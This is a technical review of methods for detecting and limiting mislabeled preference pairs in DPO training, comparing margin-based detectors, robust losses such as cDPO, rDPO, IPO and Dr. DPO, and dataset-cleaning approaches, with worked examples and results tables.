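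The two methods' results are closer than they look. If the standardized margins are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, flagging 31% of flipped pairs and 11% of the others corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. The models and training lengths may differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Both tests also understate the detectors' accuracy to some extent, because UltraFeedback contains errors of its own. Flagging one of those errors counts as a false alarm, and flagging a deliberate flip that happened to correct an error counts as a success. Suppose a share $a$ of the original labels is wrong and the detector would have an AUROC of $A$ if all of them were right. The measured value is then

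$$a + (1-2a)A$$

Even a perfect detector would score only 0.80 if 20% of the original labels were wrong. The measured score of 0.731 would correspond to a true score of about 0.79 if 10% were wrong, and about 0.89 if 20% were.

There is some evidence that the scores detect errors in the original labels. On 8,000 held-out pairs with unmodified labels, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted this disagreement with an AUROC of 0.779. However, the reward model can be wrong and may share some of the trained model's preferences.

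Flipped pairs remain hard to distinguish from ambiguous ones. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of a set of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal ratings, then scored the whole set with a model trained on the original data. The tie weight identified the equal-rated pairs with an AUROC of 0.619, and the flip weight did slightly better, at 0.659. A high flip weight may therefore mean only that neither response is better. In MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when all annotators agreed and 0.100 when most chose "tie". This difference is in the expected direction but far too small to sort individual pairs.

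### Why the model must be trained but must not have memorized

Every margin is 0 at the start of DPO, so margin-based scores cannot yet detect wrong labels. The margins of correct and flipped pairs move apart as the model learns what the correct labels have in common. Once the model starts to memorize individual labels, the gap between the two groups narrows, and random variation among pairs can easily hide the remaining difference. The margins of flipped pairs can also overtake those of ambiguous pairs, as in the five-checkpoint example.

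PLC-DPO therefore trains with the ordinary DPO loss for the first 7% of steps and makes only weak corrections to pairs whose three weights are similar. When Cho and colleagues removed both safeguards, the trained model was slightly worse than one trained with standard DPO. Extending the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training did not clearly improve detection, as the AUROC rose only from 0.731 to 0.734.

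RW-DPO's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two, depending on the noise rate. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the sharper margins of a better-trained model. But the two-epoch runs also used a stricter cutoff, −0.85 instead of −0.5, which itself makes flags more precise. If the margins are normally distributed, using the looser cutoff in the second epoch would have given a precision of about 21% at 10% noise and 46% at 30% noise. By this estimate, the stricter cutoff explains about half of the improvement and the additional training explains the rest.

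The flag rates also allow a rough check for memorization. If the standardized margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the rates at 20% noise imply an average of about 0.35 for unflipped pairs and −0.35 for flipped ones. The averages would also be equal and opposite if the model had never seen these pairs, whereas memorization would have raised both. So the model had probably memorized little when RW-DPO scored the pairs in the second epoch. This is plausible because $\beta$ was only 0.01 and RW-DPO gives less weight to suspicious labels.

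PLC-DPO's scores had changed a lot by the end of a two-epoch run. When Luo and colleagues recomputed them with the final model, the average correction was the same size for flipped and unflipped pairs. Memorization could explain this, because the final model had trained on every pair twice. The method's own corrections could also be the cause. When PLC-DPO treats a correct pair as flipped, it trains the model toward the opposite label. This lowers the pair's margin, so the pair looks even more like a flip the next time.

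### What a single label can reveal

Better training can't remove every error, because people sometimes choose the response that most others would reject. Luo and colleagues derive a limit for a detector that knows a pair's true margin $d$, defined so that a share $\sigma(d)$ of people would choose response A over response B.

Suppose $d$ is positive, so that most people prefer A. The labeler makes a choice, and then an error may reverse the recorded label. Without an error, the label favors A with probability $\sigma(d)$. With an error, it favors A with probability $\sigma(-d)$. If an error is as likely as not, the best strategy is to trust a label for A and to call a label for B an error. This strategy fails when the labeler honestly preferred B, and also when the labeler preferred B and an error turned the label into A. Either way, the probability of a mistake is the probability of a minority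 choice:

$$P(\text{mistake}) = \sigma(-|d|) = \frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

At $d = 1$ the detector is wrong 27% of the time, and at $d = 4$ it is wrong 1.8% of the time.

Errors are usually less common than that. If a fraction ε of labels are wrong, the odds that a label against the majority is an error are $e^{|d|}\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The last column assumes ε = 0.2.

| True margin | Share of people who prefer the better response | Mistakes if errors are as likely as not | Chance that a label for the worse response is an error |
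|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8% | 93% |

Below a margin of 1.39, a label for the worse response is more likely to be an honest minority choice than an error. The best detector would therefore flag no labels below that margin and miss every error on these close pairs. Correct and flipped pairs also balance at 1.39 in DPO training with 20% flips, because both calculations compare the same odds.

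The limit applies to finding out why a label favors the worse response. A detector that knew $d$ could always tell whether the label does so by checking the sign. That may be enough for training, since swapping the label would improve the data whether it came from a slip or an unusual taste. The reason matters more when the minority's taste deserves a place in the data. Labels from other people wouldn't reveal the reason, because $d$ already describes how they would choose, but asking the same person again might.

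Finding every error in a large dataset is harder still. The expected number of mistakes among $n$ pairs with margin $d$ is about $n e^{-d}$, which falls below one only when $d$ exceeds $\log n$. For the roughly 20,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback experiments, the margin would have to be about 10. At that margin only one person in 22,000 would choose the other response, and few real comparisons are that one-sided. But detection improves sharply as the errors become more obvious. In the simulations that set a minimum true margin for flipped pairs, RW-DPO found 70% of the flips when the minimum was 1.5 and 98% when it was 4.5.

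### Starting from a few checked pairs

A small set of checked labels can train the detector before it meets the noisy data. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, do this with a method called PerpCorrect. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely:

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big)$$

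Here $s$ is a text of $T$ tokens. The score for a pair is the difference

$$\log \text{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \text{PPL}(x, y_l)$$

where each text consists of the prompt and one response. A high score means that the model finds the chosen response less likely per token than the rejected one, which suggests a flip. Unlike the DPO margin, the score averages over the length of the text and doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, so it also reflects what the model found likely before preference training.

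PerpCorrect works in rounds:

1. Train a separate copy of the model with DPO on about 50 checked pairs.
2. Score every pair in the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves to the scores, with opposite means and the same spread.
3. Take the few pairs with the lowest scores as they are and the few with the highest scores with their labels swapped, and train the copy on them together with the checked pairs.
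4. Repeat the scoring and training, using slightly more of the dataset each time.
5. Choose the round in which the two curves overlap least, and swap the labels of all pairs above the point where the curves cross.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the pairs below that point, which contradicts its own definition of the score and looks like a slip.

Kong and colleagues plotted the scores for Llama-2-7B on a dataset in which 20% of the pairs were flipped. Before preference training, all the scores formed a single bell curve around zero, and nothing distinguished the flipped pairs. After training on the checked pairs, the scores formed two heavily overlapping curves, and after several rounds the curves were well separated. General preference training doesn't seem to be enough to produce this separation. For 14 public models, including chat models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average score on four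 preference datasets was always within about 0.2 of zero.

PerpCorrect gained little from having more than about 30 checked pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, the final model's accuracy on test pairs was 81% when PerpCorrect started from 10 checked pairs, 94% from 30 and 95% from 50. Using 200 added less than a percentage point. Kong and colleagues don't report what share of the flipped labels PerpCorrect found, but accuracy this high would be hard to reach if many of its swaps were wrong.

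The dataset, Golden HH, probably made the task easier than usual. It is a variant of HH-RLHF in which better, newly generated responses replace the original chosen ones, and a few dozen examples may be enough to teach a model the style of those responses. On OASST1, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, correction raised accuracy, but only to 68–71%.

A detector can also be trained on the trajectories of pairs whose labels have been checked. Qu and colleagues describe MetaPO, which learns a weight for each pair from three features: how its margin develops, how much its learning fluctuates, and how far the model has moved from the reference model. Such features could separate the three pairs in the five-checkpoint example. Over the five checkpoints, the correct pair's margin rises by 2.3 without ever falling. The flipped pair's margin rises by 1.8 overall, but its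 ups and downs add up to 2.8. The ambiguous pair's margin rises by only 0.2, with total movement of 1.0. A learned rule could combine these differences without a fixed cutoff for when early learning ends.

Methods that choose weights for training pairs to improve results on a validation set usually need fairly reliable labels in that set. A low weight means that a pair didn't help, which can happen even when its label is correct. Qu and colleagues avoid the need for checked labels by translating a prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusting the weights so that the model's preference between the two responses stays the same. But the model could hold the same mistaken preference for both versions of the prompt.

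### Held-out scores and what they cost

A detector can avoid memorization by scoring each pair with a model that hasn't trained on it, as happens during the first epoch. PLC-DPO's AUROC of 0.731 comes from a one-epoch run, so it is in effect a held-out result. However, the model scores some pairs when it has learned almost nothing and others when training is nearly complete. Standardizing the margins puts them on the same scale, but it can't make the early scores more accurate.

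Gao, Li and colleagues solved this problem by training a model on each half of the data and using it to score the other half, so every score comes from a fully trained model. However, each model learns from only half the data, and correctly labeled pairs that are too hard for it still look as if their labels were flipped.

Kong and colleagues estimate that scoring a pair takes about a third as long as training on it, because scoring doesn't require computing gradients.

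| Method | Extra work compared with an ordinary DPO run |
|---|---|
| PLC-DPO or RW-DPO | Almost none, because DPO already computes the margins |
| Scoring all pairs at five checkpoints | About 1.7 epochs of training time |
| Two models, each trained on half the data | About one more training run, plus a third of an epoch for scoring |
| PerpCorrect | Total time roughly doubles, from 12 to 24 hours in the paper's setup |

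Human checking can cost more than any of this. At 20% noise, RW-DPO would flag about 3,000 of 20,000 pairs. A person who reviewed them all would find about 1,200 flipped labels, compared with about 600 in a random sample of the same size. About 2,800 flipped labels would remain among the unflagged pairs.

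## Training losses and data cleaning that limit memorization

A detector that finds 30% of the flipped labels, with at least half of its flags wrong, can't repair a dataset. Developers can still limit the damage during training by changing how strongly a pair updates the model when the model ranks the two responses opposite to the label. DPO gives these pairs the largest gradient weights, because it weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, in units of $\beta$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. Some methods change the weights with one formula for all pairs, while others estimate which pairs to trust. Developers can also clean the data before training.

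### Smoothing the labels or correcting the loss

Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses label smoothing. It treats every recorded label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The pull on the margin $m$ becomes $1-\varepsilon-\sigma(m)$. At ε = 0.2, it reaches zero when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, a margin of $\log 4$, or 1.39, and the loss pushes larger margins back down. Correct and flipped pairs have the same target because the formula contains only the recorded label. A model that can fit each pair separately will therefore still favor the wrong response in every flipped pair, but with 80% confidence instead of nearly 100%.

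Smoothing also weakens what the model learns from the correct labels. If 200 of 1,000 pairs are flipped, a margin $M$ shared by all pairs stops growing at 1.39 under ordinary DPO. Under cDPO, the gradients from the correct and flipped pairs balance when $0.8\,(0.8-\sigma(M)) = 0.2\,(0.8-\sigma(-M))$, which gives $\sigma(M) = 0.68$ and a margin of 0.75.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it. Their method, rDPO, uses

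$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model favors the better response by a margin of 1. With a correct label, the DPO loss is 0.313. The rDPO loss is −0.020 if the recorded label is correct and 1.647 if it is flipped. The expected rDPO loss is therefore 0.313, the same as the DPO loss with clean labels.

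The pulls average out in the same way. At a shared margin of 1.39, each correct pair pulls with 0.533 and each flipped pair with 1.133. The 800 correct pairs therefore pull with a total of 427, and the 200 flipped pairs pull in the opposite direction with 227. The difference of 200 equals the pull of 1,000 correct labels under DPO at the same margin, so the shared margin keeps growing past the point where DPO would stop on this mix of correct and flipped pairs.

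On a single pair, rDPO does nothing to prevent memorization. Its gradient weight never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or one third at ε = 0.2, and the loss on a flipped pair keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Memorizing a wrong label can therefore lower a flexible model's loss more under rDPO than under DPO. The correction works only where correct and flipped pairs affect the same features and can offset each other.

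Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantee for a model that adjusts $d$ weights on fixed features. With $n$ pairs and a noise rate of $\varepsilon$, the model's error is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore takes 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. The method also requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which they suggest tuning by cross-validation.

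### A fixed target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the problem that each pair has few labels. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time. When they do, DPO treats the preference as certain, as it does with a single label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is less affected because its reward models usually underfit.

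IPO, an alternative to DPO, uses a loss proportional to $(m-\tfrac12)^2$, where $m$ is the model's margin in favor of the response labeled as preferred. The target margin is therefore one half whether the label is correct or flipped. If 20% of labels are flipped and the model has the same margin toward the better response in every pair, the average loss is lowest when that margin is 0.3.

IPO thus limits how strongly a model can memorize a wrong label. But until the margin $m$ reaches its target, IPO's gradient weight is proportional to $\tfrac12-m$, so it keeps growing as the model more strongly favors the response labeled as worse, whereas DPO's gradient weight levels off at 1.

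### Losses that give up on contradicted pairs

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the opposite approach. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\Big(\text{mean of }\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

where $\beta'$ controls how strongly the method discounts pairs with a high loss. With $\beta'=1$, the pull of a pair is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ divided by the average of $\sigma(m)$. It is strongest for undecided pairs and fades on both sides.

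The table compares the pulls at ε = 0.2. The IPO column is scaled to start at the same value as DPO, and the Dr. DPO column assumes an average $\sigma(m)$ of 0.5.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 3.50 | 0.09 |
| −1.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.89 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.89 | 0.32 |
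| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | −2.50 | 0.09 |

Under Dr. DPO, a correct pair with a margin of 1.39 and a flipped pair with a margin of −1.39 produce gradients of equal size, so 800 correct pairs always outweigh 200 flipped ones and the two groups never cancel out. A label that strongly contradicts the model's preference also produces too small a gradient to be memorized quickly.

Statisticians call a loss with this property redescending, because the influence of an observation falls back toward zero as it becomes more extreme. Luo and colleagues describe Hölder-DPO, from 2025, as another redescending loss, one that can also locate mislabeled pairs. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, shrinks the gradients of pairs with uncertain labels and alternates this training with filtering. The filtering step chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for the pairs' losses $\ell_i$:

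$$\min_w \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i = K$$

For fixed losses, the solution keeps the $K$ pairs with the lowest loss and discards the rest. This amounts to small-loss selection, repeated during training.

All of these methods also discount correct labels when the model's predictions contradict them. For example, the loss treats a rare case in which the short answer is better the same way as a labeling mistake.

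### Correcting single pairs

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO turn their estimates for each pair into different updates. Cho and colleagues mix three losses, using the clean, flip and tie weights that PLC-DPO computes from the standardized margin:

$$L_{\text{PLC}} = -q_{\text{clean}}\log\sigma(m) - q_{\text{flip}}\log\sigma(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first term reinforces the label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls the margin toward zero. PLC-DPO then blends this with the ordinary loss:

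$$L = (1-a)\,L_{\text{DPO}} + a\,L_{\text{PLC}}, \qquad a = \gamma\left(\frac{\max q - 1/3}{2/3}\right)^{0.8}$$

The strength $\gamma$ rises to at most 0.85. If the three weights are equal, $a$ is 0 and the pair trains as in DPO.

For example, with equal starting weights, a pair whose margin of −0.5 is one standard deviation below the average has a flip weight of 0.91 and an $a$ of 0.76. DPO would pull toward the recorded label with a strength of 0.62, while PLC-DPO pulls with a strength of −0.07 because the reversal mostly cancels the ordinary update.

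RW-DPO starts each pair's reliability weight $w$ at 1 and updates it when the standardized margin $z$ is negative:

$$w \leftarrow \min\left\{1,\ \frac{v}{1+v}\cdot\frac{1}{1-e^{-|z|}}\right\}, \qquad v = (e^c-1)\,\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\log w}{\log w_s}\right\}$$

Here $c$ is the cutoff below which the method starts to treat a label as unreliable. As the weight $w$ falls, $v$ also falls, which makes it easier for $w$ to fall again. Once $w$ drops to $w_s$, the next update sets $w$ to 0 and the label counts as fully reversed.

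With $c = 0.85$ and $w_s = 0.3$, the weight of a pair at $z = -2$ falls from 0.66 to 0.54, 0.46, 0.37, 0.22 and then 0. Luo and colleagues set $w_s$ to 0.005 for the language model, and the same pair's weight settles at 0.64. Near a margin of zero, a weight of $w$ multiplies the pair's gradient by $2w-1$, so this pair keeps 28% of its gradient. A pair at 0.54, the minimum weight in those runs, keeps 8%.

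### Weights that a second network learns

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues proposed learning the weighting rule. Their method, PACMR-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $g = \sigma(a\,m + b)$. A small network sets $a$ and $b$ from the margin and from the sum of the two responses' changes in log-probability. The network learns from back-translated prompts, which should leave the model's preferences unchanged.

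They also derive the ideal weights. In the earlier case where 95% of people prefer response A but random flips leave it with 77% of the labels, a label for A needs about 5.7 times the weight of a label for B to recover the margin that clean labels would give. Nobody knows these percentages for real pairs, so the network has to learn to approximate the weights.

The learned weights distinguished the flipped pairs, but less clearly as noise increased. The last column is the flipped pairs' share of the total weight, calculated from the two averages.

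| Data and flips | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

On the summaries with 20% flips, the weights halved the effective noise rate. On dialogue with 40% flips they changed almost nothing.

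### Why the corrections start late

These methods judge labels by the margin, which is zero for every pair at the start. Early miscorrections can also reinforce themselves.

Starting with ordinary DPO also steers RW-DPO toward the solution that treats most labels as correct. The RW-DPO objective alone doesn't rule out a model that treats most labels as wrong and learns the opposite of what people want, because reversing all of the model's preferences and replacing every weight $w$ with $1-w$ would explain the recorded labels equally well. In the language-model runs, the first 43 of 621 updates used ordinary DPO.

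PLC-DPO combines a similar warm-up with the factor $a$, which limits corrections on undecided pairs. With 20% of preference labels flipped, only 1.9% of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training. Removing the warm-up alone made little difference for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose average win rate against DPO was 57.9% without it and 58.3% with it. In a smaller model, removing both safeguards lowered the average from 59.0% to 48.9%, so the factor $a$ probably accounts for much of the benefit.

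PACMR-DPO delays training the small network without using a schedule. It trains the network only on pairs where the model gives one response a probability of at least 60%, meaning a margin of at least 0.41 in either direction, and no pair meets this threshold at the start.

### Win rates with flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared several of these methods in the UltraFeedback experiments described earlier. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. Win rates are against a model trained with two epochs of DPO on unflipped labels. The last three columns average the results for 10%, 20% and 30% flips.

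| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean | Mean after one epoch | Mean accuracy on clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 29.3 | 66.2 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 30.4 | 64.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 39.2 | 62.4 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 39.3 | 63.0 |

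DPO, cDPO and rDPO gave almost the same results after one epoch, as their formulas predict. While margins are near zero, the gradients of the three losses differ only by a constant factor, which the optimizer largely cancels. By the end of the second epoch, the margins had grown enough for the differences between the losses to matter. cDPO was then limiting margin growth on all the pairs whose labels the model agreed with, while rDPO was still increasing those margins.

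Qu and colleagues found the same ranking with Llama-2-7B, trained for one epoch and judged by GPT-5.1. With 20% of the preference labels flipped and ties counted as half a win, the win rates against standard DPO on the two datasets were 39–40% for cDPO, 29–33% for IPO, 63–66% for rDPO, 70–72% for Dr. DPO and 72–74% for PACMR-DPO.

Much of PACMR-DPO's advantage doesn't require a learned rule. Qu and colleagues tried the fixed weight $g = \sigma(m)$, which gives nearly the same gradient as Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$. This weight scored within three points of Dr. DPO in all six tests. The learned weights added about seven points on summaries with 40% of labels flipped and five or six on dialogue with 30% flipped, but two points or less elsewhere.

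### Repaired labels or more effective training

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates near 54% at every flip rate, but RW-DPO's corrections seem too small for label repair to explain its result. With 20% of labels flipped, RW-DPO removed an average of 4% of the weight from each pair, and 43% of the removed weight came from flipped pairs. Near a margin of zero, this reduces the flipped pairs' share of the pull on the model from 20% to about 18%. Ordinary DPO gained only 4.2 points when the flip rate fell from 20% to 10%, so a two-point reduction should add about one point, whereas RW-DPO gained 12.

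PLC-DPO's corrections, recomputed from the final model, fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. The corrections made during training may have been more precise, but the two methods reached the same win rate with very different measured precision, so precision can't have mattered much.

After one epoch, both methods also beat DPO by about 11 points on unflipped data, compared with five or six points when 30% of the labels were flipped. The methods may have corrected errors already present in UltraFeedback, but better labels should also have improved accuracy on clean pairs, which instead fell by two to three points.

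The gain more likely comes from selectively weakening the pairs that contradict the model. This reduces opposition to the direction the model has already taken, so it moves further in the same number of steps. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes the margins even larger. Restraining margins in general doesn't explain the gain, because cDPO and IPO do that and performed worse than DPO. DPO training was also far from finished in these runs, since a second epoch on unflipped labels added 12 points. A third epoch of DPO, or a comparison at equal KL divergence from the reference model, would show how much of the advantage remains.

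Some results from Cho and colleagues are harder to fit into this account. On two other datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO was no better than DPO with the original labels, winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons, but it won 72.3% and 69.5% after 30% of the labels were flipped. Label repair would explain this, but so would faster training, if DPO learned enough with the original labels and learned more slowly after the flips.

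All the methods eventually got worse on HH-RLHF, but PLC-DPO did so later than the others. At 45% of training, its win rate was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the alternatives. A method that only sped up training should have declined sooner. Reversed and tie losses limit some margins, which may protect the model on a dataset with many poor responses.

### Cleaning the data first

Cleaning a dataset before training avoids relying on preferences the model has only partly learned. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each version with DPO, and scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that was not used for cleaning.

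The most consistent method was a majority vote. Six public reward models judged every pair, and Yeh and Li removed the pair or flipped its label if more than half of the models disagreed with the label. The table shows the average reward.

| Dataset | Uncleaned | Contradicted pairs removed | Contradicted labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
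| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five of the detection rules had both a removal and a flipping version. Across the four datasets, removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat the uncleaned data in 13 of 20 cases, and flipping did so in three. Yeh and Li also report how often each model won or tied against one trained on uncleaned data, but these rates are harder to interpret because counting ties as successes puts two equally good models above 50%.

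On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing pairs by majority vote gave a reward of 8.48, but removing only those that all six models contradicted gave 3.27, about half the reward without cleaning. A stricter version of the same rule shouldn't do that much harm, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

Cleaning also helped with losses designed for noisy labels. Removing examples by majority vote raised rDPO's reward on all four datasets, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on HH-RLHF. Without cleaning, rDPO scored below DPO on all four.

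### Why removal usually beats flipping

In PrefCleanBench, removing flagged pairs often helped where flipping their labels hurt. Simple counting would not predict this. Suppose each correct label scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, removing all 100 pairs raises the total by 20 and flipping them raises it by 40. If only 40 are wrong, removal lowers the total by 20 and flipping lowers it by 40. By this count, flipping has twice the effect of removal in the same direction, so it should be the better choice whenever removal helps.

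A wrong label may do more harm than a correct one does good, which could explain why removing flagged labels can help when flipping them hurts. Suppose a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −3, and 40 of 100 flagged labels are wrong. Removing all 100 raises the total by 60, while flipping them lowers it by 80 because it also makes the 60 correct labels wrong. Such an imbalance is plausible in DPO, which gives more weight to labels that the model contradicts.

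Flipping labels can't fix pairs that are bad with either label. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged prompts were only greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions with no product data, and the responses were generic or made up. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

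Results from a method that ignores labels support this second explanation. The method keeps the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and intentions, according to an automatic tagger, and it raised the reward on three of the four datasets. However, part of the benefit may come from the smaller size of the dataset rather than its quality, because fewer training steps per epoch leave less time for memorization or over-optimization.

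### Why PLC-DPO seemed to need reversal

An experiment by Cho and colleagues appears to contradict PrefCleanBench. They trained on UltraFeedback without added flips, removing one part of PLC-DPO at a time, and measured each version's average win rate against DPO across four benchmarks.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| Without the tie loss | 57.6% |
| Less weight for uncertain pairs, no reversal or tie loss | 53.4% |
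| Without the reversed loss | 51.6% |

Dropping the reversed loss eliminated more than 80% of the gain. When the margin $m$ is negative, the tie loss, $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, equals the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$. If the two remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one, a contradicted pair has the same loss as in DPO. The experiment therefore took away PLC-DPO's only means of weakening contradicted labels, and it doesn't compare reversing contradicted pairs with removing them.

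The version that gives less weight to uncertain pairs doesn't test removal either. A pair that strongly contradicts its label doesn't count as uncertain, so it can keep nearly all of its influence toward that label.

Methods that weaken or discard such pairs without reversing them perform nearly as well as PLC-DPO. RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO's win rate in tests by Luo and colleagues. In tests by Cho and colleagues, ROPO averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback across three larger models, compared with 60.7% for PLC-DPO. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k with 30% of labels flipped, ROPO was within three points of PLC-DPO. With the original Nectar labels, however, ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with DPO, so discarding pairs can hurt performance when few labels are wrong.

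Reversing flagged labels should help when the detector is nearly always right. Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which they flipped only clear-cut labels. A version of RW-DPO that allowed full reversal corrected between 27% and 85% of the flips, and 98–99% of its reversals were right. But when they tuned the settings on clean validation data, the best settings mostly reduced weights instead, because reversing a few correct labels did more harm than reversing a wrong one did good. They didn't attempt reversal on the language model, where at most half of the flagged labels were actually wrong.

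## When human errors follow a pattern

In most experiments with known flips, researchers chose the flipped pairs at random. People's mistakes are often less random. A rater in a hurry may pick the longer answer without reading either closely, and others may favor answers that flatter them or sound confident. If many raters make the same mistake, the text of the responses predicts it, and a model can learn it like any other preference. The model then fits the wrong labels early in training, so stopping early doesn't help and the loss on those pairs looks normal.

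### The same noise rate with and without a pattern

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the longer response is better in 700 of them. In one version, 20% of all labels are flipped at random. In another, 20% of all labels are flipped, but only in pairs where the shorter response is better, so every wrong label favors the longer response.

| | Random flips | Flips that favor length |
|---|---|---|
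| Longer response better: correct and flipped labels | 560 and 140 | 700 and 0 |
| Shorter response better: correct and flipped labels | 240 and 60 | 100 and 200 |
| Surplus of labels for the better response | 600 | 600 |
| Surplus of labels for the longer response | 240 | 800 |

At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight. If the model represents quality and length equally strongly, the two surpluses show how strongly the data pull it toward each. With random flips, the pull toward quality is 2.5 times as strong as the pull toward length. With the patterned flips, the pull toward length is stronger from the first update.

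Suppose a model can recognize both features and has learned what the pairs have in common without memorizing any of them. Its best margin for each kind of pair is $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the share of those pairs whose label favors the better response. With random flips, $q$ is 80% for both kinds, so the model favors the better response by a margin of 1.39. It contradicts exactly the 200 flipped labels, and a detector that flags high-loss pairs therefore finds them all.

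With the patterned flips, only a third of the labels are correct among pairs where the shorter response is better. The best margin for these pairs is −0.69, so the model prefers the worse response. Its preference matches all 200 flipped labels and contradicts the 100 correct ones. The same detector flags only those 100 correct pairs, and removing them leaves 900 pairs whose labels always favor the longer response. The model can fit the wrong labels without memorizing them, so their counterfactual memorization scores would be close to zero.

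The noise rate among pairs that look alike to the model determines the outcome. If the bias had reversed only 120 of the 300 labels, 60% of that group would still be labeled correctly, and the best margin would be 0.41 in favor of the better response. Early learning could still help then, but only once the model could distinguish quality from length.

### Flips that depend on a feature

The Pythia experiments in *Learning Where It Matters* included such a bias. The label flips depended on response length and favored shorter responses, whereas people usually favor longer ones. The table compares accuracy on test pairs after random and length-dependent flips.

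| Flipped labels | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

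Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model, beat DPO at every rate of random flips. When the flips depended on length, Dr. DPO was 10 points ahead at a 10% flip rate, but from 20% on it was less accurate than both DPO and random guessing (50%). This is probably because the model had by then learned to favor short responses, so Dr. DPO gave less weight to correct labels that contradicted this rule. DPO's results are erratic, with lower accuracy at 10% than at 20%, so gaps of a few points may be chance, but Dr. DPO's 13-point drop between those rates is harder to attribute to chance.

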